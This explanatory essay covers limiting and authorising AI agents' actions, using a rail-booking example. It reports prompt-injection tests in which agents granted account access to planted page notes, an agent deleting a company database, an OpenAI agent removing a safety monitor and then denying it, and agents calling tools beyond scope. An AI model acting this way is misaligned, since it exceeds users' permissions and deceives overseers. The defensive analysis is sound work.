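The signature doesn't show that Anna understood the limits. AP2 is supposed to provide "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", but the agent drafts the mandate, so it still has to infer what she wants. If it misreads £120 as £220 and Anna approves the screen without reading it, the mandate for £220 is valid. This could plausibly happen, since Yan's participants approved many actions that overreached. The signed record would then count against her, whereas a chat log might have shown that she asked for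 £120.

The user doesn't always sign the mandate herself. In one of AP2's two arrangements, the agent provider's software collects her approval, and the provider then signs with its own key. Anyone checking the mandate has to trust that the provider asked her and that its agent can't use the key by itself. A signature also can't prove that she had the right to spend the money. If one of the cards belonged to Anna's employer, her fingerprint wouldn't prove that the employer had agreed.

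The standards also don't specify who pays when something goes wrong. AP2 is meant to provide evidence that card networks can use when they assign liability, and Mastercard's specification excludes disputes and legal compliance. A mandate might still improve an American consumer's position. Under the official comments, limits she privately sets on someone who has her card don't protect her until the bank is notified that the person's authority has ended. A payment mandate can show the bank those limits before any money moves, but it is an open question whether that would count as the notice the rules require.

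The approval screen should show the total, the seller and the expiry time in plain words next to Anna's original request, so that her signature is better evidence that she understood what she was approving. It should also point out any term the agent added. "You didn't give a price, so the agent suggests a limit of £120" is more likely to make her think than a form with the number already filled in.

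### Anna's ticket

Suppose the rail company accepts AP2 and Anna wants to go out while the agent books. She approves the six terms on her phone. Her open checkout mandate names the rail company and allows one ticket for any of the three trains. Her open payment mandate names the same company and her credit card, sets a maximum of £120 and expires at 6 p.m. on Wednesday.

The agent finds a ticket for £112. The company adds a £4 booking fee to the total without listing it separately, and offers a seat upgrade for £9.

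| Basket | Total | Within the £120 ceiling? | Only listed items? | Fits the mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | £112 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ticket and booking fee | £116 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ticket and seat upgrade | £121 | No, £1 over | No | No |
| Ticket, booking fee and seat upgrade | £125 | No, £5 over | No | No |
| Seat upgrade alone, as a second payment | £9 | Yes | No | No |

The agent should buy the ticket and pay the fee, for a total of £116. It can't avoid the fee, and Anna's ceiling included fees.

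The £9 seat upgrade is within Anna's £120 limit, but she hasn't given permission for it. An agent that checked only prices could buy the ticket for £116 and then the upgrade, since each payment is below the limit. Anna would pay £125 in total and get something she never requested. AP2's item check would reject the upgrade because it isn't on her list, and her grant covers only one purchase anyway.

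A cheaper fare wouldn't change this. If the ticket cost £105, the basket with the fee and the upgrade would come to £118, which is under the £120 ceiling, but the upgrade would still be unlisted. The ceiling is the most Anna will pay for the ticket, and the agent may not spend whatever is left over.

The agent may mention the upgrade when it reports back. If Anna wants the upgrade and the agent hasn't paid yet, she can approve the exact £125 basket, which gives the agent a new permission rather than extending the old one.

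These checks could go wrong because of how the seller lists its charges or how the wallet interprets amounts of money. If the booking fee were an item in the basket, Anna's mandate would have to include it, and AP2's matching rule would then reject a basket without the fee, because every listed item has to be present. If the company sold the upgraded seat under the same item number as the ordinary one, the item check wouldn't detect the difference. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of pence or cents, so Anna's ceiling should be 12000, but one example in the documentation gives a maximum of 100.50. A wallet that treated 12000 as pounds would allow a hundred times what she approved, so developers should test this before the wallet handles real money.

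Many sellers won't support AP2 yet. On their websites, the agent should fill the basket, show Anna the seller, the ticket, the £116 total and the card, and wait for her approval before paying. If her bank asks her to confirm the payment, she should do that herself, as with a login code.

The payment page may also freeze after the agent submits the order. Anna approved only one ticket, so the agent shouldn't try again until it knows that the first attempt failed. It can check the orders in her rail account, which it already has permission to use for this booking. If no order appears there, the company may still have charged the card, so the agent should tell Anna and let her check with her bank before it tries again.

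## Limiting what the agent can reach

A designer can make Anna's permissions more reliable by making it technically hard for the agent to exceed them. Her wallet will block payment for a £140 ticket even if the agent is convinced she wants it, but her signed-in mailbox has no similar protection.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This rule, called least privilege, limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to check when something goes wrong.

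It was one of eight design principles that Levchenko (2017) was still using to teach computer security in *CSE 127*. Two others apply directly to agents. Under fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until a rule grants it. A mistake in such a rule tends to block access, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions can allow access unnoticed. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, without relying on an earlier check after the permission has changed.

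*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a related failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

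A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who isn't entitled to it. In Hardy's example, a compiler used its authority to change billing records that the customer had no right to change. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing records.

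Running an agent in a user's whole session risks both problems. Anna's task needs only a few of the resources the agent can reach through her session. The agent also acts with Anna's authority, and any page it reads can influence what it uses that authority on.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested this on a purpose-built website. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, but a note on the page presented an outsider's request for account access as an unfinished step. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish some setup work, and the page supplied an outside address to receive the account's billing data. In all 73 runs without a defence, the agents granted the access or registered the address. When the note was harmless, they did so in none of 92 runs. Websites commonly defend against forged requests by checking that a request came from their own form,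 but this doesn't help here because the agent fills in the real form.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that better models will remove the problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), he calls language models "inherently confusable", because a model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it and has no separate channel for instructions. He recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model. He also passes on the rule that a model reading someone's content should have only the privileges that person would have. Taken literally, this would stop Anna's agent from paying once it had read a seller's page, so a shopping agent needs a more precise rule.

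### Four ways to narrow an agent's reach

Before limiting an agent's access, a designer should check how much access the task needs, which may be less than the agent's plan needs. In Zhou and Zhang's formal version, the agent considers the plans that would do the job well enough and looks for a plan π whose required permissions A(π) are all within the permissions G it has already been granted (A(π) ⊆ G). For example, if the agent needs a meeting time, it can ask Anna, which requires no access, instead of searching her mailbox.

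The weakest of the four means is a separate account for the agent, like the agent accounts in Windows. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) makes a distinct identity for the agent a basic requirement, so that a system can tell it from the user. On a laptop without agent accounts, Anna could get part of the benefit from a separate browser profile signed in only to her rail account. The agent would then need a new login to reach her mailbox or calendar. But a separate account keeps access to whatever she shares with it, so the agent's access tends to grow from task to task.

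A sandbox is stronger because it also limits what the agent's commands can do. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has one by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands in the current project folder without asking, but its commands have no network access. It must ask before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. Some folders inside the project are also read-only, including `.codex`. The cloud version makes passwords and keys available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work.

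With those defaults, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database might still have found the token, but it would have had to ask before contacting Railway. The boundary can also be less strict than a complete network ban. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) describes a list of destinations that agents used by the company's staff may reach, a list of blocked ones, and an approval step for unfamiliar ones. A similar list for Anna could include the rail company and leave out her webmail. But the list couldn't easily distinguish buying a ticket from changing her password, because both happen on the same site.

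A token limited to bookings can enforce that distinction, if the service offers one, and it can expire on Wednesday evening. Ganesan has proposed, but not yet built, tokens backed by a mandate that the user signs. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The harness, not the model, supplies the site's address, so an agent lured to a fake rail site would have no usable credential there.

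A user's limit can get lost when software turns it into a token. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the token carries a general permission to send mail. The mail service would check the token correctly and still let the agent write to Bob. South points out that tokens also do nothing if the agent can go around them by clicking through the user's browser.

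A policy derived from the task is potentially the strongest of the four, because it can limit the recipient, the amount, the order of steps and the number of times the agent may act. It also expires when the task ends. The other three are still useful for enforcing it.

### How Chrome limits its agent

Chrome's agent works in the user's own browser, so Google can't just give it an account with no logins. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design that sets limits for each task instead. It sorts origins, which are roughly individual websites, into two sets:

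- **Read-only origins.** The agent may read their content.
- **Read-writable origins.** The agent may also click and type there.

Chrome withholds content from any other origin, even an advert embedded in a permitted page. The agent can send what it has read only to the writable origins. For Anna's trip, a timetable site could be read-only and the rail company's site read-writable, while her webmail would be in neither set. Before the agent visits a new site, a gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the task. This function isn't given web content, so text on a page can't influence its decision. When the model composes a web address, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because an address can carry private data to an attacker's server.

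A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks each action the agent proposes. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the page itself, and vetoes the action if it doesn't serve the user's goal. After a veto the agent makes a new plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. Withholding the page protects the critic from text planted there but leaves it with less information. If the agent wants to press "Continue" at a rail checkout, the critic may not have been told that the page has added travel insurance.

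Some steps need the user's confirmation as well:

| Step | How Chrome handles it |
|---|---|
| Opening a sensitive site, such as a bank's or one with medical records | Chrome checks a fixed list and asks first |
| Signing in with a saved password | Chrome asks first, and the model never has direct access to the password |
| Completing a purchase or payment | The agent tries to pause for permission, or asks the user to finish the step |
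| Sending a message | The same |

A fixed list always gives the same answer, but the checks for purchases and messages rely partly on models that can miss a case. A model also helps set the boundary that the browser enforces, because the gating function is a variant of the critic. The first release tracked only the read-writable set and had no separate limit on reading. In August 2026, Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* again described keeping the agent to origins relevant to the task, and added that a company's restrictions on an employee's data also apply to the employee's agent.

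### Who writes the policy when needs emerge

Limits on which sites an agent can use are too coarse for some tasks, but more detailed rules are harder to write in advance. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay an invoice without saying whom it is from, because the name is in an email. Someone then has to decide what the agent may do once it has read that email. If a model rewrites the rules in response to what the agent reads, an attacker can write text that gets the model to permit more.

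Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that settles a choice the agent is already permitted to make from a request to extend that permission. For example, the agent can use a company directory to find the address of a contact the user has already approved. If a document contains a request to copy in someone else, the agent needs approval from a person who can give it.

*Trident* (2026) builds this separation into the software by dividing the agent among three models. A planner chooses the actions but never reads raw text from untrusted emails or pages, which is handled by a second model that has no tools. Before either starts, a third model writes the policy using only the user's request, the tool descriptions and an administrator's standing rules. Ordinary code checks the output of all three.

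In the paper's example, a manager forwards a caterer's invoice and the user asks the agent to deal with it. The policy model has no information about the caterer, but it can choose a template that allows one payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor on file. When the agent looks up the vendor, the code fills in the account number from the company's own records, so the rule doesn't cover an account number planted in the email. If the agent proposes an action that no rule covers, the user decides whether to approve that one action, provided the standing rules allow it. She can also request a new rule, which the policy model drafts from her words and the code checks before she confirms it.

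The planner still needs some information from the email, which it gets through closed questions. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among three vendors carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The code counts these answers against a budget β, and counts signals of an action's success or failure against a second budget σ. With everything else fixed, an attacker who controls the email can steer the agent into at most 2^(β+σ) different courses of action, so the attacker can't change the plan if both budgets are zero.

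That bound is loose in practice. The median run in the main test used 19 to 26 bits of β alone, and 2¹⁹ is more than half a million. The budgets never ran out in these tests, so the protection came from hiding the text, from the policy and from the user's decisions.

The main test had 45 tasks, most of which depended on what an email or document said, and used four models.

| | Unprotected agent | *Trident* |
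|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 12.9–68.1% | None if the user refuses every request that shows the attacker's action; 3.4–4.8% if the user approves everything |
| Tasks completed under attack | 20.2–68.1% | 54.2–74.2% |
| Approval requests per attacked run | None | 0.91–1.25 |
| Cost per run | $0.005–0.045 | $0.10–0.24 |

The researchers chose older models because the newest ones resist these particular attacks, so the left-hand column doesn't measure the risk from current agents. The zero holds only if the user never misses an attack. Tasks were also much harder to complete when the choice of actions depended on the email's contents, with success rates between 22.0% and 41.4%.

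The same test supports keeping untrusted text away from whoever writes the policy. Progent, an earlier system, lets a model update the policy as results arrive. When every update was approved, attacks succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs. *ActGov* (2026) also restricts the model to proposing rules, which limit a task to the fewest tools and resources it needs. A checker searches the rules for gaps and conflicts.

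### Passing permission to sub-agents

An agent may hand part of its task to a sub-agent, another agent that it directs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces the chain from the user to the company that deploys the agent, then to the main agent, the sub-agent and the tool. It argues that every action at the end of this chain should stay within what the user originally delegated.

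A capability can enforce this if its holder can derive a weaker version to pass on but never a stronger one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits each action to the intersection of everyone's authority along the chain:

A(effective) = A(user) ∩ A(agent) ∩ A(sub-agent)

Suppose Anna lets her agent make bookings in the rail account, and it calls on a sub-agent that has general permission to edit accounts. The sub-agent still can't change her password, because the agent didn't have that permission. One way to build this is with tokens called macaroons. A holder can add restrictions to a macaroon, but nobody can remove them. Ganesan applies the same principle to mandates, so a sub-agent's mandate can't list more services or actions than its parent's, or expire later.

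Ordinary OAuth tokens suit these chains less well. Ibrahim and Li note that a coding agent that passes work to a ticketing agent would need several nested tokens, whose contents stay fixed even if circumstances change.

A limit on quantity has to apply to all sub-agents together, not only to each grant. If Anna wants one ticket and her agent lets two sub-agents each buy one from different sellers, both can follow their instructions and still leave her with two. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which a sub-agent reserves the only permitted purchase before it pays. Checking the record and reserving the purchase have to happen in one step, or both sub-agents could find the purchase unreserved and go ahead. A retry should reuse the original attempt's identifier so that the seller can recognise a duplicate.

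Stopping the main agent may not stop its sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor has ended "orphaned instances", and advises that withdrawing a permission mid-task should interrupt every agent that depends on it. Interrupting them won't cancel an order already on its way to a seller. If Anna calls off her trip, the agent should stop its sub-agents and then check with the rail company whether an order went through.

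### A policy for Anna's journey

A model could draft the policy below from Anna's request and her answers about the meeting and payment, before the agent opens any web page. Command rules in OpenAI's Codex can similarly allow a command, prompt the user or forbid the command.

| Decision | Action | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Read public train times and the rail company's site | The browser's list of sites |
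| Allow | Sign in to the rail account with the saved login | The browser, which fills in the password itself |
| Allow | Buy one standard return to Leeds for Thursday, on any of three trains, for up to £120 on the credit card, by 6 p.m. on Wednesday | The wallet and the rail company, using Anna's signed mandate |
| Allow | Save the ticket in the agent's own folder and print one copy on her usual printer | The agent's account and the harness |
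| Ask | Buy a ticket on any other terms | The harness, followed by a new mandate |
| Ask | Register with a site, cancel a booking, or read the email that contains the ticket | The harness |
| Deny | Open the rest of the mailbox, the work calendar, the family drive or Anna's other files | The agent's separate account and the sandbox |
| Deny | Use the webcam, microphone or location service | The operating system |
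| Deny | Anything else | The harness |

Anna needs to see only the purchase terms. The last line is the fail-safe default, which covers actions nobody thought of, such as changing her rail password. It is harder to enforce than the others because the harness has to detect a password change from a series of clicks. A token from the rail company that only allows booking would be safer.

### When the train is cancelled

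Suppose that on Wednesday afternoon, before the agent has paid, the rail company cancels all three trains. Another operator has a train that would get Anna to Leeds in time. The ticket costs £98, and only that operator's website sells it.

The agent may read the cancellation notice and look up the other train, because the policy allows it to read public train times. It can't buy the ticket, because neither the seller nor the train matches her mandate, so the "ask" line applies even though £98 is under her ceiling. The agent should ask her one question that covers the cancellation, the new train, the seller, the price and whether she would need to register. If she agrees, she signs a new mandate for that basket, and the browser lets the agent type on the operator's site for this purchase.

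The cancellation notice might also link to a company that sells replacement tickets. The agent can rely on the notice as evidence that the trains aren't running, but the link doesn't add that company to the sellers Anna's policy allows. If it did, anyone able to edit the page could choose whom she pays.

If the agent has already bought the £116 ticket, it has used up her permission, and a refund won't restore it. When it asks her about buying another, it should tell her that she may be out of pocket for both tickets until the refund arrives, and whether the new operator will accept the old ticket.

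If Anna is asleep or in another meeting, the agent will wait and she may miss the train. She could avoid this by agreeing in advance to a template that lets the agent buy one replacement ticket from an operator on an official list if the rail company confirms a cancellation. This is probably worth setting up for someone who travels every week, but for one trip it gives the agent extra spending power it will most likely never need.

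### Do tight limits defeat themselves?

The main objection to tight limits is that they stop useful work, and people who get tired of them switch them off. A missed train is a small example. Hardy had the same problem at Tymshare, where each new restriction on opening files broke other legitimate programs, and the rules eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Protecting an agent can reduce the number of tasks it completes. In the main test of *Trident*, with GPT-4.1 and no attacks, an unprotected agent completed about 86% of the tasks and the protected one completed 60.7%. CaMeL, an earlier design that fixes the plan before reading any data, completed 7.4%. Few people would tolerate an assistant that failed that often. Codex has a switch nicknamed "yolo" that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts, though OpenAI advises against using it. Users of other agents also loosen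 their controls.

Still, a limit is most useful when the model has misjudged the situation, because its good intentions don't help then. When Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise a grant, 7 of 10 attacks on the consent screen still succeeded. Hossen next left the model unchanged and had the website compare each request with a list, fixed before the agent started, of what the user's task had authorised. The agent sent the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs, and the website rejected it every time. The website allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

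In that experiment, the limit did not prevent any useful work. But Hossen controlled the website, and the permitted tasks named the exact account or address. Real services would have to accept such a list from the agent's harness, and real users are often as vague as Anna. The result supports strict limits on the few actions users can specify exactly, such as making payments and granting access, more than it supports strict limits on everything.

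Limits also have to make sense to people, or people won't keep them. Saltzer and Schroeder's list includes "psychological acceptability", which Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* explains as matching the user's idea of what the system protects. Anna can understand "this agent can't open my email" more easily than a list of token scopes. She should also be able to relax one limit for one task, so that she doesn't turn them all off when her train is cancelled. Employers can go further and set limits that staff can't override, as OpenAI does with the settings that keep Codex in its sandbox.

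Even a well-chosen limit leaves the agent some freedom. It could pick the slowest of Anna's three trains, and every check would pass.

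## Instructing and training the model to stay within its permission

An agent that picks the slowest of Anna's three trains can obey her limits and still serve her badly, because the limits don't include her preference not to spend an extra hour travelling. Limits also work poorly inside a single website. The agent needs Anna's railcard details, but if its browser lets it open the account that holds them, it can also read her past journeys. So even within tight limits, the model has to decide what Anna meant. Developers try to influence that decision with published rules and training.

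### What OpenAI's rules say

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) required an agent to work within a scope that it and the user both understood. The scope covered the sub-goals the agent could pursue, the side effects the user would accept (such as money spent) and the points where the agent had to stop for approval. The agent had to stay within this scope even when going outside it looked better for the user, unless the user or developer approved a wider scope.

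One example in that version is close to Anna's case. A user asks an agent to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking, the agent lists the dates, the hotel area, a total budget of $4,000, the account it will use and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether these are right. After the user confirms once, the agent can work alone. The text also warned against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because they may get used to approving everything.

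A separate rule required the agent to minimise side effects and to prefer steps it could easily reverse. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, for example, it should offer to archive them instead. Some users would find this fussy, since they did ask for deletion, but they would only have to send one reply.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The company argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how the model should use past conversations and memories to judge what someone wants.

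*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. One exception is the side-effects rule, which OpenAI moved from root level, where nobody can override it, to user level. A user can explicitly override a user-level rule, but the model can't infer an override from context. Anna could tell her agent not to worry about side effects, but it couldn't conclude this from her being in a hurry. The move may change little in practice, because the earlier scopes already let users accept side effects. A designer building on the scope rule should take its wording from the new text, since OpenAI moved and reworded many passages.

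The new Spec says that a model that only follows instructions literally fails in cases users didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. The model may raise something the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her choice "as a decision the user has already made". It should check with her when she might regret a request on reflection, or when it finds an opportunity she might want. It also shouldn't delegate a forbidden step to get around a prohibition.

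Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles of action, and thinks the October update increased the difference. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and should not take high-stakes actions on its own that the people it works for have forbidden or would forbid if asked. It says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. On long tasks, the constitution suggests that Claude find ways to keep working while it waits for an answer.

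The two companies' agents could behave differently when a user would probably agree to something but hasn't. Under OpenAI's 2025 scope rule, the agent has to ask before taking even a small step outside the scope. Claude's constitution seems to leave more room for a low-stakes step that the user wouldn't mind.

Google does not appear to publish comparable rules for Gemini. The nearest document is probably its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), organised around safeguards and risk assessments. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

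### How a rule reaches the model

The simplest way to give a model a rule is to write it into the instructions that accompany each task. This takes almost no effort, and a developer can change the rule in minutes, but the model may not comply, as Hossen's attacks on a consent screen showed.

Developers can also train the model on examples. They can show it good responses to imitate, or have people or another model choose the better of two responses and train it to produce more of the preferred kind. Someone who compares only the final answers may prefer the fuller one without knowing that the agent opened three extra accounts to write it, so the judges also need to see the agent's actions.

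In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. An agent's reward often depends on whether the task succeeded, which can favour overstepping. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0. An agent that stays in scope succeeds 60% of the time, and one that also tries any token it finds succeeds 90% of the time. Trying tokens raises the average reward by 0.3, so training would encourage it. If the trainers subtract a penalty for overstepping but detect only half the cases, the penalty has to be greater than 0.6 to outweigh the gain.

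If the penalty is large, the model may learn to avoid the action even when the user has permitted it. Trainers could counter this with pairs of tasks that differ only in what the user allowed, like the pairs Qu and colleagues used for testing. The model would then earn the full reward only if it used the token only in the task where the user allowed it.

Developers disclose little about whether they train this way or how well it works. They seem to have published no figures on how often a model overstepped before and after training aimed at the problem. OpenAI concedes, as it did in October 2025, that its models still fall short of the Spec, and it is experimenting with other ways to train them. Constantin adds that the company disclosed an incident a week before the update, in which an OpenAI agent got rid of a safety monitor and later denied it.

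### OVERACT: how far agents go beyond the user's words

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much private data agents retrieve beyond what a request needs. Its 720 test requests covered eight areas, including banking, healthcare, travel and smart homes. The agent had six tools in each area. In banking, for example, one tool returned the account balance and another listed recent transactions.

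For each request, the researchers defined permission as the smallest set of tools that would satisfy the user's literal words. If two sets were equally small, they chose the one that exposed fewer kinds of personal data. Any tool that was merely helpful or likely to be useful later counted as excess. Two people labelled the original 240 requests separately and agreed closely (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.91). The researchers then reworded the requests so that each need appeared in precise, moderate and vague versions.

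Seven models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families ran every request three times, and all seven exceeded the literal scope. On average they called 1.72 tools for each one needed, ranging from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3's low ratio is weak evidence of restraint, since it also missed a fifth of the tools it needed. Travel requests were slightly worse than average, at 1.83.

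The wording of the request made the largest difference. The agents stayed almost exactly in scope when requests were precise, but called 2.7 times as many tools as needed when requests were vague. In half of the excess calls, the agent looked up more information closely related to the request.

The paper explains this as a response to unequal costs. Let θ be the chance that a tool is needed, c⁻ the cost of leaving out a needed tool and c⁺ the cost of calling an unneeded one. The expected cost of leaving the tool out is θc⁻, and the expected cost of calling it is (1 − θ)c⁺. Calling is therefore the cheaper choice when

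θ > c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻)

If skipping a needed tool call is four times as bad as making an unneeded one, the agent should call any tool with more than a 20% chance of being needed. Training that rewards finished tasks and ignores privacy would push that threshold towards zero.

Two further results fit this account. Changing the temperature, a setting for how random the model's output is, made no detectable difference, so the excess isn't just noise. The excess grew as more tools were offered, then levelled off at about 24, apparently because most of the added tools had nothing to do with the request. When the researchers added related tools instead, the excess was much higher. This suggests that connecting a second travel account would increase the excess more than connecting Anna's heating would. But the researchers present the account as an interpretation, because they didn't train any models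 and so couldn't show that a reward for finishing tasks caused the behaviour.

### What reduced the excess

The researchers added one of five instructions to the prompt and ran all the requests again.

| Instruction | Tools called per tool needed | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | About 0.94 |
| Use only the tools on this list | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Do only what the user explicitly requested, even if more would help | 1.42 | 0.89 |
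| Access the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| State what the user is asking for, then do only that | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| Ask one question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 0.74 |

The permission list worked best because it named exactly the tools in the researchers' minimal set, so the models no longer had to work out what the request implied. When the researchers added tools outside that set to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. A designer can write an exact list for a routine task like printing a file, but for most requests, someone would first have to work out which tools the request implies, which is the problem the list is meant to solve.

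Asking a question looks worse in the table than it should because the test had no second turn in which the user could answer. An agent that replied "Which aspect of your trip?" to "Help me with my trip stuff" scored zero for that request. Restating the request didn't help at all, which suggests that the models understood it and went beyond it anyway.

The researchers also designed a method called SelfAudit that needs no list. The agent plans its calls, matches each one to specific words in the request, and, before acting, removes any it can't justify. They tested it on four models, using only moderate and vague requests. The ratio fell from 2.28 to 1.68, and a measure of the personal data exposed by excess calls fell by 43%. The share of needed tools that the agent called also fell, from 0.94 to 0.89.

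Most of the benefit came from the removal step. When the agent had to justify its calls but not remove any, the ratio rose to 2.42, because the models treated having a reason as permission. An agent asked only to explain why it needs the mailbox may therefore give a good explanation and still open the mailbox. Designers should also instruct the agent to drop any call that the user's words don't support.

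These figures come from tests with simple tools, and the ones the paper describes only retrieve information. The figures don't measure how often an agent would buy or send something without permission. None of the models tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Is literal wording the right measure?

A literal standard makes scoring simple, because a program can compare two lists of tools without anyone judging what the user wanted. The researchers acknowledge that it also counts some welcome help as excess. They distinguish what the literal words authorise from what a particular user would prefer and from what a company's policy allows.

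The vague requests show the difficulty best. For "Give me an update on my finances", the only permitted tool returns the current account balance. A human assistant who reported that balance and ignored the savings account would seem obtuse. The researchers took the permitted set from a more precise wording of the request, so the agent had to match a request the user never made. Some of the rise from precise to vague requests therefore comes from how the researchers built the test.

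To check their standard, they asked people to judge 340 of the excess calls as if they had made the request themselves.

| Judgement of the extra call | Vague requests (205 calls) | Moderate requests (105 calls) | Precise requests (30 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 16% | 8% | None |
| Neutral | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| Unwanted | 64% | 79% | 93% |

The standard matches what people want better than the finance example suggests. Even for vague requests, people rejected almost two-thirds of the extra calls and wanted fewer than one in six. But they were imagining themselves as the user, and might have accepted more of the calls if they had seen a useful answer.

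Literal scope is a reasonable way to compare models on private data, but it would be a poor training target. A model that learned it perfectly would treat Anna's request as permission to print tickets and little else, since she doesn't mention buying any.

### Generous and strict readings of silence

People delegate so they can stop thinking about details, which is a reason to interpret their permission generously. Agency law lets human assistants fill gaps in their instructions for the same reason. Users also can't foresee every obstacle, so an agent that stops whenever its instructions don't cover a situation is least useful when the user most needs help. Stopping to ask can also delay the whole task until the user sees the question.

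One argument for being strict is that doing too much is harder to correct than doing too little. If the agent does too little, Anna can usually tell it to continue. If it buys the wrong ticket or reads her letters, she can't fully undo that, and she may never learn that it read them. A bad guess about what she wants is also likely to recur across many users and products. In OVERACT, different models tended to choose the same excess tools, with an average overlap of 76% between two models' choices.

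The cost formula suggests why neither reading suits every action. Choosing a window seat when Anna prefers the aisle does little harm, so the agent can act on a modest guess about her taste. If a wrong purchase would harm her nine times as much as a missed one, the agent would need to be more than 90% sure that she would agree to it. Even then, being sure that she would agree is different from having her agreement, as in the case of Emily's deleted emails.

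An agent should interpret the user's goal broadly but its permission to use resources narrowly. It can assume that Anna wants to arrive before the meeting starts and choose the train and seat accordingly, but it shouldn't assume that she would open another account, spend more or have it write to someone. OpenAI similarly said in 2025 that an agent may suggest how a user could approach a difficult colleague but should never message the colleague by itself.

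### When Anna's train is sold out

Suppose Anna typed her terms into the chat, and her harness lets the agent pay without a wallet checking the basket. Her terms allow one standard return on any of three trains, for up to £120. If one train has sold out, even a strict agent can book another of the three, because she listed it.

On Tuesday evening, however, the agent finds that standard tickets for all three trains are sold out. The first train still has a first-class seat for £118. A fourth train has standard seats for £84 but arrives twenty minutes after the meeting starts.

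| | Generous agent | Strict agent |
|---|---|---|
| First-class seat, £118 | Buys it, because Anna wants to be on time and the price is under £120 | Doesn't buy it, because she said "standard" |
| Later train, £84 | Rejects it, or buys it and tells the organiser she will be late | Doesn't buy it, because it isn't one of the three |
| What Anna hears | "You're booked in first class" | "Standard tickets on your three trains have sold out" |

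The generous agent may have done what Anna wanted. But her employer might not reimburse first-class travel, which would leave her with a £118 ticket she probably can't return. The strict agent kept to her terms but left her to finish the search, even though it already had permission to read the timetable.

A better agent would look up the alternatives and send one message: "Standard tickets have sold out on all three trains. Shall I book first class on the first one for £118, or a standard seat for £84 that gets you there twenty minutes late?" If the site holds seats for free, the agent can keep the first-class seat in the basket while it waits for a reply.

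If Anna doesn't reply before the last seat goes, she misses a meeting that the generous agent would have got her to. An agent can make this less likely by asking earlier. If its first search shows that only a few standard seats are left, then when it asks about her budget, it can also ask whether first class would do if they sell out.

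## Choosing who approves an action at the limit

When the standard tickets sell out, Anna's agent has reached the limit of its permission. It can ask Anna, refer the action to a reviewer model, drop the action, or go ahead. The permission is Anna's to give, so asking her seems natural, but it protects her only if she considers the question before answering.

### How carefully people answer

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts are for routine commands that should be approved, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Part of the gap may exist because users can reject a plan in Claude Code just to ask for changes. Still, people seem to engage more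 with questions about what they want than with questions about technical steps.

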